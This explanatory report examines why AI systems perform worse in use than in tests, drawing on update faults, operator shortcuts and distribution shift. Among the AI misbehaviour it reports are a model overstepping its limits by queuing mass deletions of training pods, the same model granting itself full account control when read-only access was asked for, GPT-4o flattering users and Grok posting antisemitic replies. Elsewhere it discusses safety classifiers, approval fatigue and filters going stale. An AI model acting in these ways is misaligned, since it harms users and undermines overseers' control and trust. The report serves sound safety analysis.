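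A larger A/B test might not have helped, because it would still have measured users' approval, which had helped train the model to flatter. The fault therefore looked like an improvement. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its release tests, but it published no sycophancy rates from before and after the update, so nobody outside the company can calculate a use-to-test ratio.

### Old instructions in Grok

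A change outside the model caused a fault in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users of the social network X can prompt Grok by tagging it in a post. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

xAI later explained what had happened in a statement that the web page *Groks instructies* reproduces at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, xAI changed some of the code that prepares requests before they reach the model. This unexpectedly added a set of instructions that the company had stopped using. They told Grok, among other things, not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. If a thread already contained hate speech, Grok tended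 to join in.

Staff noticed the replies the next morning and switched the bot off at 3:13 p.m., about 16 hours after the change. They found the responsible lines through experiments that included removing instructions to see what changed. xAI says it normally tests each new model alone and then again as part of Grok, with the system prompt and tools in place. It gives no test results for the July 7 change. Any earlier results came from a configuration without the old instructions. The model hadn't changed, and xAI says its other services were unaffected.

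xAI's explanation may be incomplete, because the company had also changed Grok's public system prompt within days of the incident. The new version told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune (2025) that xAI had made the change on the Monday, July 7. PolitiFact, citing The Verge, dates it to the holiday weekend just before. xAI blames only the old instructions, and outsiders can't run the two sets separately to find out how much each contributed.

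### Serving faults at Anthropic

A model can also get worse even when its weights and instructions stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three overlapping faults in the systems that run its Claude models.

| Fault | Began | Fixed or reversed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sent requests to the wrong servers | August 5 | From September 4 | At first 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4, then 16% in the worst hour |
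| A wrong setting corrupted the output | August 25 | September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, errors in code |
| A compiler fault disrupted the choice of the next token | August 25–26 | September 4–12 | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, possible for two other models |

The first fault lasted 30 days before Anthropic began to install the fix, which took until September 16 to reach all of Anthropic's own platforms. The fault became much more common on August 29, when engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests across servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If someone's first message went to the wrong server, their later messages were likely to go there too.

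Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first tell their reports from the usual variation in feedback. The company says its evaluations missed the faults because the tests were too noisy and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.

Some invented figures show how easily a test can miss a fault like the first one. Suppose Claude normally answers 80% of a benchmark's questions correctly, but only 50% when the question goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of questions go there, the overall score drops by

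0.008 × (80 − 50) = 0.24 percentage points.

On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the score typically varies by about 1.3 points by chance, so nobody would notice a smaller drop. If 16% of questions were affected, the score would drop by 4.8 points, which is large enough to notice, but only if the test questions went through the same routing as customers' messages. For this reason, Anthropic said it would start running evaluations continuously on its live systems.

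In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that some servers occasionally dropped the most probable token, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, but the workaround had also been hiding the deeper compiler fault. All of these faults affected the quality of Claude's responses, and Anthropic doesn't report that Claude became more willing to help with dangerous requests.

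### Claude Code in 2026

Despite better tests, users complained again in spring 2026 that Claude had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to three changes in the company's products.

| Change | In use | Days | What Anthropic found before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | March 4 – April 7 | 34 | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
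| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 – April 10 | 15 | No fault in code reviews, automated tests or use by staff |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 – 20 | 4 | No decline during several weeks of tests |

In the first case, the tests did detect a small loss of quality. Anthropic thought the extra speed was worth it, but users disagreed.

The second change had a programming error. When a user returned after more than an hour, the software was supposed to delete Claude's earlier reasoning once, to save money. Instead, the software deleted reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had done things, much as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the official ARC-AGI-3 harness. The error appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for staff to reproduce. Anthropic has since said more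 of its staff will use the same version as customers.

The third change was a prompt instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between tool uses and 100 words in most final answers. After complaints, Anthropic ran a wider range of evaluations while removing one line of the prompt at a time. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. So a suitable test existed, but Anthropic hadn't run it before release.

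Han, Jung and Lee point out in *SURE* that an update may raise a model's total safety score and still bring back failures that an earlier version had suppressed. Suppose the old version fails 30 of 1,000 safety prompts and the new one fails only 20, including 12 that the old version handled correctly. The new version has a better overall score, but an operator whose customers mostly send requests like those 12 will be worse off after the update.

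### Old models, old filters and unpatched software

Many businesses have the opposite problem and keep using a model long after better ones are available. Datadog sells software-monitoring tools, and its *State of AI Engineering* draws on records from more than a thousand of its customers. In March 2026, 22% of these customers still used GPT-4o, the most common model in the records, although OpenAI had already removed it from ChatGPT. Datadog's customers tend to be serious about software performance, so the figures may not hold for businesses in general.

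An old model isn't necessarily dangerous. If nothing else has changed, its safety results still apply, and the operator has had time to learn its weaknesses. But an operator who keeps it misses any improvements in newer models. In OpenAI's mock workplaces, for example, Astra caused harmful outcomes much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Developers eventually force users to switch models by shutting old ones down, but the shutdown date can depend on the seller. Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic stopped offering it in April 2026. For one of Cohere's models, the difference was 338 days.

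In *When the Model Retires*, Kim (2026) studied what operators do when a model is about to be shut down. Kim searched the code-sharing site GitHub for code changes that replaced a model OpenAI, Anthropic or Google was retiring. Two people checked a sample of 300 changes, and Kim used their judgements to correct the totals. An estimated 82% of the replacements came after the shutdown date. Only 27% of these late replacements came within a month of that date, and 55% within three months.

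The checkers classed 40% of the late changes as repairs to something in use and most of the rest as planned changes or tidying, so not all of these applications had stopped working. But some failures were hard to spot because the software hid the error message and kept running. One application meant to identify dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time. The study covers only public code and misses projects whose owners never replaced the model.

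Longer notice seems to reduce late replacements. Between 86% and 97% of replacements were late when Anthropic gave 60 to 76 days' notice for three of its older models, compared with about 13% when OpenAI gave a year's notice for its Assistants API. The Assistants API took more work to replace, which may have encouraged people to plan ahead, so notice may not explain the whole difference.

Operators that replace a model late can also easily skip testing the new one, because they may have to install it in a hurry after the application has already broken. Only 4.5% of the programmers' notes mentioned an evaluation or a set of regression tests, and 11% of the changes added a line of code that checks results. Some programmers probably ran tests without mentioning them, but most of the changes only replaced the old model's name with the new one's.

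A filter can go out of date even if nobody changes it. People find new ways to word forbidden requests, and a filter trained on last year's wording may miss them. A model update can also slightly shift the internal activations that some filters read, and those filters may then become unreliable while still giving confident scores. Figures on how many filters are out of date are hard to find. Only two of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's audit flagged safety-relevant changes, so an operator may not hear about a change that means it should retest its filter.

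The ordinary software around a model also needs updates. Datadog, which sells security products, found that 87% of organisations were running software with known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit. The median software component was 278 days out of date, up from 215 days a year earlier. These figures cover software of all kinds, and having an exploitable vulnerability does not mean an organisation was attacked. But if the furniture shop leaves a vulnerability in its order system unfixed, a thief may be able to issue refunds without tricking the assistant.

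### The Patriot battery at Dhahran

During the Gulf War, a fix for a Patriot missile battery arrived one day too late. On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. The battery, which was defending the nearby air base, never fired at the Scud. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to an error in how the battery's computer handled time.

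After the radar detected a missile, the computer used the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to calculate where to look next. This search area is called the *range gate*. The computer counted time in tenths of a second, as a whole number, and had to convert the count into seconds. A tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimals, and the computer had room for only 24 bits. The computer scientist Robert Skeel worked out that the stored value was too small by one part in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, gives the error after 100 hours, or 360,000 seconds, as

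360,000 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.343 seconds.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The system lost its target once the range gate had shifted by half, which took about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. GAO's figure of 687 metres for the shift implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the Scud speed GAO gives elsewhere, 3,750 miles per hour, the shift would be about 575 metres, still far too much for the system to keep its target.

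Engineers designed the Patriot to defend Europe against aircraft and expected it to run for only a few hours before moving. In the Gulf, crews kept the batteries in fixed positions and left them running.

The Army learned of the problem two weeks before the attack. On February 11 it received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Officials assumed that other users weren't running their systems for so long, but they still corrected the software and released the new version on February 16. Nobody used the Israeli data to do the simple calculation that, at 2.5% an hour, the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours and the system would stop working. On February 21 the Army warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long. The corrected software did not reach Dhahran until February 26, the day after the attack, because wartime transport was slow.

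Crews could have avoided the error by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have put the battery out of action about 0.3% of the time. Even a correct range gate might not have saved the barracks. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the Army's documents didn't support its claim that Patriots had succeeded against 70% of the Scuds.

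The missing fix is only half of the explanation, according to Skeel. The computer tracks a missile by subtracting the time of one radar pulse from the time of another. If both times are too small by the same proportion, the errors almost cancel. Let t₁ and t₂ be the true times and δ = 2⁻²⁰. The calculated difference is then

t₂(1 − δ) − t₁(1 − δ) = (t₂ − t₁)(1 − δ),

and for pulses one second apart the error is a millionth of a second. But when the Army adapted the Patriot to faster missiles, programmers added a more accurate way to convert the time. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, and they didn't put it in all of them. When the computer subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, the result was

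t₂ − t₁(1 − δ) = (t₂ − t₁) + δt₁,

and the extra term δt₁ grows for as long as the system runs. So an earlier, incomplete update had made a harmless error dangerous, and the update that would have corrected it arrived too late.

### Weighing an update against a delay

An operator with a known fault and an untested fix can install the fix now or test it first. Suppose the known fault does h units of harm a day and testing takes w days. The update has a probability q of bringing a new fault, which would do b units of harm a day for d days before somebody noticed and reversed it. If the tests would catch such a fault with probability c, it is better to test first when

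c × q × b × d > h × w.

In an invented example, a fault in the furniture shop's assistant causes ten wrong refunds a day. Testing the fix takes five days, so the delay causes 50 wrong refunds. The fix has a 5% chance of introducing a new fault that would cause 200 wrong refunds a day, and the tests would catch that fault half the time. If the shop would take four days to notice and reverse the new fault, testing prevents 20 wrong refunds on average, fewer than the delay causes, so the shop should install the fix at once. If the shop would take 34 days, the time it took to reverse the lower default in Claude Code, testing prevents 170 on average, so the shop should test the fix first.

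Of these quantities, q is the hardest to estimate. Companies publish long explanations mostly for updates that went badly, so we can't use the cases from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic to estimate what share of updates makes a system worse. Developers also use updates to fix problems, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's early tests. However, the same model was worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting obstacles in its work.

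Updating very quickly and updating very slowly both seem to be common. Datadog found that half of organisations adopt new versions of software libraries within 24 hours of release, although the median component is nine months old. Organisations that install everything on the first day have little time to discover a bad version, and falling nine months behind gives attackers time to use known faults.

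A temporary measure can make the choice easier by reducing h, the harm done while the operator waits. Restarting the Patriot would have reduced h, and OpenAI reduced it by changing the system prompt on the Sunday night before it restored the old version of GPT-4o. The furniture shop could turn off automatic refunds for five days while it tests the fix.

Being able to undo an update also makes updating less risky, because it shortens d. OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o within about a day because it still had that model. The shop can also return to last month's system prompt, but not to a model that the developer has shut down, so it is safer to test a replacement model while the old one is still running.

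## Shortcuts by the people who run the system

When the furniture shop first tried its assistant, a member of staff read every large refund request before approving it. In the December rush, the same person approves 60 of them in ten minutes. The model, its instructions and the refund software haven't changed since the trial, but the staff member's review now provides very little protection.

An *operator shortcut* is a departure from the conditions under which a system was tested or approved, made to save time, money or effort. The term excludes malicious misuse, such as a clerk using an AI assistant to send refunds to a friend, and honest mistakes in following the procedure. It also excludes loosening oversight in planned stages and checking the results of each. Letting an agent act without approval, for example, is a shortcut only if a person approved the agent's actions in the safety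 tests.

The shop's staff could take shortcuts by:

- switching approvals off, so that refunds go out unseen
- giving the assistant full access to the payment system when it only needs to look up orders
- still reviewing refunds, but barely reading them
- no longer checking a weekly sample of conversations
- letting an assistant meant for delivery questions advise customers on fixing a bookcase to a wall.

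### How people supervise coding agents

Most of the data on supervision comes from programmers, who were among the first to use agents widely. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, which at the time required users to approve each action by default. People who had used it fewer than 50 times let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in over 40%.

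Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by Claude before it stops), compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work overall and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, because someone who approves every step has little reason to interrupt.

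The Decoder, a news site about AI, was less impressed and stressed that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow or doing too much (17%). Some people interrupted because they had enough help to carry on alone. The 9% is therefore not a count of harmful actions caught. Interrupting also comes too late to stop a deletion that takes one second.

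The study doesn't settle which reading is right, because it doesn't report how much harm each kind of supervision failed to prevent. It suggests that most unsupervised actions carry little risk. Only 0.8% of the actions that customers' agents took through Anthropic's API appeared to be irreversible, although Claude itself classified the actions.

Later figures point more to carelessness. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of requests for permission, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* had warned against skipping checks outside isolated environments, where an agent can't damage anything valuable. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these sessions were isolated, so it's unclear how many were shortcuts. The 97% approval rate is also weak evidence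 of carelessness, since most requests are for routine commands and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too.

### How much a reviewer catches

Planting a dangerous request is a better way to find out whether people read the requests. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers, who didn't know what the study was measuring, refused the command only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

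Anthropic ran the same commands through *auto mode*, in which a classifier checks each action instead of the user.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the commands. Adding the testers' judgement would have raised that to only 89.6%.

The testers had nothing of their own to lose, and programmers are probably more careful with their employer's database. Anthropic was also arguing for auto mode. The decline over a session may partly reflect differences between people, since the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. But even if real users catch three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

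People did better in another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026). Participants who received a permission request for every action that went beyond the task approved 40.3% of those actions.

These catch rates determine how much damage a shortcut does. Let c₀ be the share of bad actions that reviewers catch in tests and c₁ the share they catch in use. If the agent proposes bad actions equally often in both, the use-to-test ratio is

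(1 − c₁) / (1 − c₀).

Suppose the shop's staff caught 90% of bad refunds during the trial but catch only 5% in December. Then 9.5 times as many bad refunds go through. If they had caught only 13.6% during the trial, switching approvals off would increase bad refunds by 16%. The largest gaps therefore come from tests with unusually careful reviewers, like the highly trained operators in the Army's developmental tests.

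Accident reports alone can't show how much automatic approval adds to the danger. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems that agents had caused with files, and 80 of them (28%) involved automatic approval. But a quarter of Claude Code sessions start with the checks off, so 28% is about what one would expect if automatic approval made no difference. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different samples.

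### How departures become normal

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites earlier research which found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Organisations can change in a similar way. The best-known account of this concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas inside the shuttle's booster rockets, but the gas had eroded them on several earlier flights. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that engineers studied the damage and used putty as an extra seal, and that NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning safely. NASA also waived its requirements for the O-rings, according to Retro Report's *lessons from the challenger tragedy*,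 so flying with some erosion no longer broke any rule.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the *normalisation of deviance*. Each departure that does no harm becomes part of the standard against which people judge the next one. Vaughan found that NASA's managers were following the agency's norms, which had gradually become more permissive, rather than gambling recklessly. She saw the same "gradual slide into disaster" in the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after years in which foam had broken off the fuel tank without destroying a shuttle.

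A run of safe flights is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. The space shuttle had flown 24 times before the Challenger disaster. Even if every flight had carried the same risk, 24 successes would have been consistent with a loss rate of up to 12%, at the 95% confidence level used in the rule of three. A shop that has skipped its refund checks 24 times without trouble has equally weak evidence that skipping them is safe.

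*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) offers a more general model, in which work takes place inside three boundaries. Beyond the first, the company goes out of business; beyond the second, the workload is more than staff will accept; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe. Management pushes for efficiency and staff look for the easiest way to do the job, and both pressures move the work towards the safety boundary. Safety campaigns counter these pressures, but costs and workload are obvious every day, while the safety boundary may not be visible until somebody crosses it.

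This can happen even if each person takes only a small risk. Rasmussen describes how different parts of a shipping company each tried to save money or time before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, and none could see the combined effect. At the furniture shop, one manager might raise the limit for automatic refunds while another cuts the review team and a third cancels the weekly sample. Each of these changes might be safe without the other two.

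### Looking for drift in the data

Drift is easy to find after an accident, so the theory needs a test that it could fail. The theory predicts that people will check less carefully the longer they work without incident, even when the work is as risky as before.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. They compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth. Approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general, and the agents' submissions weren't getting smaller.

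Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. That argument isn't very strong, because better code would also lead reviewers to approve more and comment less. The companies behind the agents updated them during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. More than a quarter of the reviewers became less approving over time, and reviewers still approved fewer than half of submissions in the latest reviews.

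The planted commands are a better test, because they were just as dangerous late in a session as early on. The fall from 17% to 5% is what the theory predicts. But the fall is fatigue over a single session, whereas Vaughan describes an organisation changing its standards over years.

The closest thing to NASA's waivers in these data is a rule that lets an agent run certain commands without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one such rule, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules allowed almost any command. The figures show exceptions turning into standing permission, but not why. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. To tell these explanations apart, an operator could plant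 known faults every month for a year and check whether its reviewers catch fewer over time.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash. The crash shows what can happen when a company removes several safeguards and relies on the one that remains, although the car was still in development and had not been released.

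The car was a Volvo with Uber's driving system added. A human operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The times below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards a phone |
| 5.6 | The system detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle |
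| 5.2 to 1.5 | It keeps changing the classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | It predicts a collision but holds back from braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The system sounds an alarm and begins to plan a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away, at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't work out that she was crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

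Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and emergency braking. Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving, because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, its system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber could have solved these technical problems before the crash. Afterward, it changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo to set priorities for the brakes, and the two systems then ran together.

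The one-second delay was meant to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. If the strongest braking Uber allowed could not prevent a collision, the system was designed to leave it to the operator to brake hard and make the impact less severe.

Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second person, who recorded unusual events and helped watch the road. Uber then gave both people's jobs to one operator. It said that a new tablet had made recording easier and that the change allowed it to run more cars.

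The operator had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. A television show was streaming on the operator's phone throughout the trip, and the operator was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. An attentive person would have had two to four seconds to react. Uber banned phones and had a camera pointing at the driver's seat, but supervisors rarely watched the videos. In the ones they did watch, they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in under a year. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos.

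The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. It also cites research showing that people are worse at noticing a machine's failures when those failures are rare. People can therefore get worse at supervising a system as it becomes more reliable. Suppose the furniture shop's agent proposes a bad refund in one case in 100 and staff catch 90% of them, so a bad refund gets through in one case in 1,000. If a new model makes a tenth as many mistakes but staff relax and catch only 5% of them, the rate barely falls, to 0.95 in 1,000.

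### A near miss at Anthropic

Anthropic has described a long session inside the company in which Claude tried to stop processes on about 2,000 pods (groups of programs running together) and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of processors in the middle of training runs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. If the user had switched off all checks, nothing in Claude Code would have stopped the deletions. A user approving each command by hand might have stopped them, but after 50 requests the testers were catching only about one dangerous command in 20.

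In another session, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full control of the account. A hurried user could have approved Claude's choice with one click. Anthropic published only a few sentences on each case, as evidence that auto mode works, and didn't explain why Claude acted as it did.

### When the rules are unworkable

Calling all this "operator shortcuts" arguably blames people for designs that nobody could use as intended, and Rasmussen would largely agree. People at work almost never follow rules to the letter, and civil servants can go on strike just by doing so. After an accident, it is easy to find and punish someone who broke a formal rule by following normal practice.

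For coding agents the objection seems mostly right. Users who turn off approvals often do so to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. The requests can also be impossible to judge. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. A developer who tests such a system with someone who carefully investigates every request should expect worse results in use, because operators can't maintain that level of care.

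The objection is weaker for the Tempe crash, because the operator was streaming a television show, which supervising the car did not require. But Uber had asked one person to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours, and it had already caught other operators using their phones. After the crash, it brought back the second operator and installed cameras that sent an alert when the driver looked away for several seconds.

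A system that asks for permission less often isn't necessarily safer. In the initial randomised sample of the permission experiment, people who wrote their own rules in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked each time. Only 16 people in that sample wrote rules, and the difference could plausibly be from 10 to 40 points.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for many customers in August 2026, so working without step-by-step approval is now the normal way to use Claude Code. Like NASA, Anthropic changed its rules to fit what people were already doing, but it first compared how many dangerous commands manual approval and auto mode let through. It also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose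 their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Auto mode still allowed 11% of the planted commands, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but wants more independent evidence that it resists prompt injection. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) says he would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. That kind of limit works even when nobody is paying attention. If the furniture shop's payment system caps the assistant's refunds at $500 a day, a clerk who approves everything unread can't lose the shop more than that.

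## The same system with real users and real inputs

Suppose the furniture shop runs exactly the configuration it tested, and its staff check refunds as carefully as they did in the trial. The assistant may still make more mistakes in use, because customers don't write what the testers wrote. Customers may also misunderstand or ignore its answers.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs in a test and the inputs in use. Some inputs may be of a new kind, or the mix of familiar kinds may change. If pᵢ is the share of inputs of kind i and rᵢ is the misbehaviour rate on that kind, the overall rate is

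r = Σ pᵢ rᵢ.

Suppose the assistant gives a wrong delivery date 10% of the time when a message has no order number and 0.1% of the time when it has one. In the shop's tests, 1% of messages had no order number, so the overall error rate was about 0.2%. If 20% of real customers' messages have no order number, the rate is about 2.1%, or about ten times as high, even though the assistant handles each kind of message exactly as before.

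A shop that knows the real mix can correct its estimate by reweighting the test results, but this doesn't work for kinds of message that the tests left out. The formula also leaves out what happens after the reply. If a customer misreads a correct date and waits at home on the wrong day, the problem comes from how the customer used the output, not from a shift in the inputs. These two causes are harder to separate in a conversation, because what people write next depends on how they understood the last reply.

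Some of the best evidence on both comes from medicine, where researchers can compare a system's output with doctors' judgements and patients' records.

### Eye screening in Thailand and India

Google built a system that uses photographs of the eye to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. The system was more than 90% accurate in the lab, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Thai nurses had been sending such photographs to specialists and waiting up to ten weeks for a result. The system could in principle give one in ten minutes.

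Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used Google's system to screen for diabetic retinopathy. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* reports rejection rates of 8% to 39% in Thailand. Google had trained the system on high-quality scans, but the nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet added to the delays, and one nurse reported screening only ten patients in two hours.

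Google's team then changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside each patient's records, and only people who needed an appointment had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

None of this shows that the system's diagnoses were less accurate in the clinics. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, measured its accuracy in 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The system found 91.4% of the cases of vision-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked its work, and it raised about as many false alarms as they did. The study excluded patients if the clinic couldn't photograph both eyes.

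By 2025 the system had screened more than 600,000 people in Tamil Nadu, India. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025) had ophthalmologists grade a random sample of 4,537 images from 45 sites and compared the results with earlier studies. The table shows three of the results for sight-threatening disease.

| Study | Cases the system found | People without the disease whom it cleared |
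|---|---|---|
| Thailand, past screenings (2020) | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| Thailand, live trial in clinics (2022) | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| India, routine use (2019–2023) | 95.9% | 94.9% |

The system missed slightly fewer cases in routine use than in the study of past screenings (4.1% against 5.0%), but false alarms were about 2.5 times as common (5.1% against 2.0%). The patients and cameras differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Google had also set the system to favour finding disease, which tends to produce more false alarms. Still, the results show that a system can do better than in its tests on one kind of error and worse on another.

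In the Indian sample, the system referred every patient with severe disease whose image it could grade. There were only about 146 such patients, so by the rule of three the true miss rate could be as high as 2%. The sample also left out images on which the graders couldn't agree, and these were probably harder than average. The system still couldn't grade 20.9% of the images, or 32.5% for patients over 60, while the human graders couldn't grade 13.1% overall. It referred these patients too, so the ungradable images mostly led to extra appointments rather than missed disease.

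A larger shift in the inputs can reduce performance more. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes a different algorithm, which the Singapore Eye Research Institute developed on images from patients with dilated pupils. Experts usually take such images in hospitals with table-top cameras. In India, field workers went from house to house with handheld cameras and photographed 11,199 people without dilating their pupils. The algorithm found 63% of the eyes that needed a referral, and only 30% of the eyes it flagged needed one.

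### Two versions of a sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic Systems, which sells software to more than half of US hospitals, released a model in 2018 that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 means the ranking is perfect.

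*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), by Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others, tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, despite raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Of the patients it raised alerts for, 12% had sepsis or developed it during their stay.

| Model and patients | AUC reported by Epic | AUC found by outside researchers |
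|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–2019 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.63 |
| Version 2, four health systems, 2023–2025 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Version 1, the same four systems | – | 0.65–0.84 |

Distribution shift may have had little to do with the result in the first row, which people often cite as a model failing in the real world. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated it from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and left out scores that came after the clinician had acted. Version 1 of the model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could score well by picking out patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. Singh said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides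 had defined the onset of sepsis differently. Much of the gap in the use-to-test ratio is test error, as in the avionics disputes over what counts as a failure.

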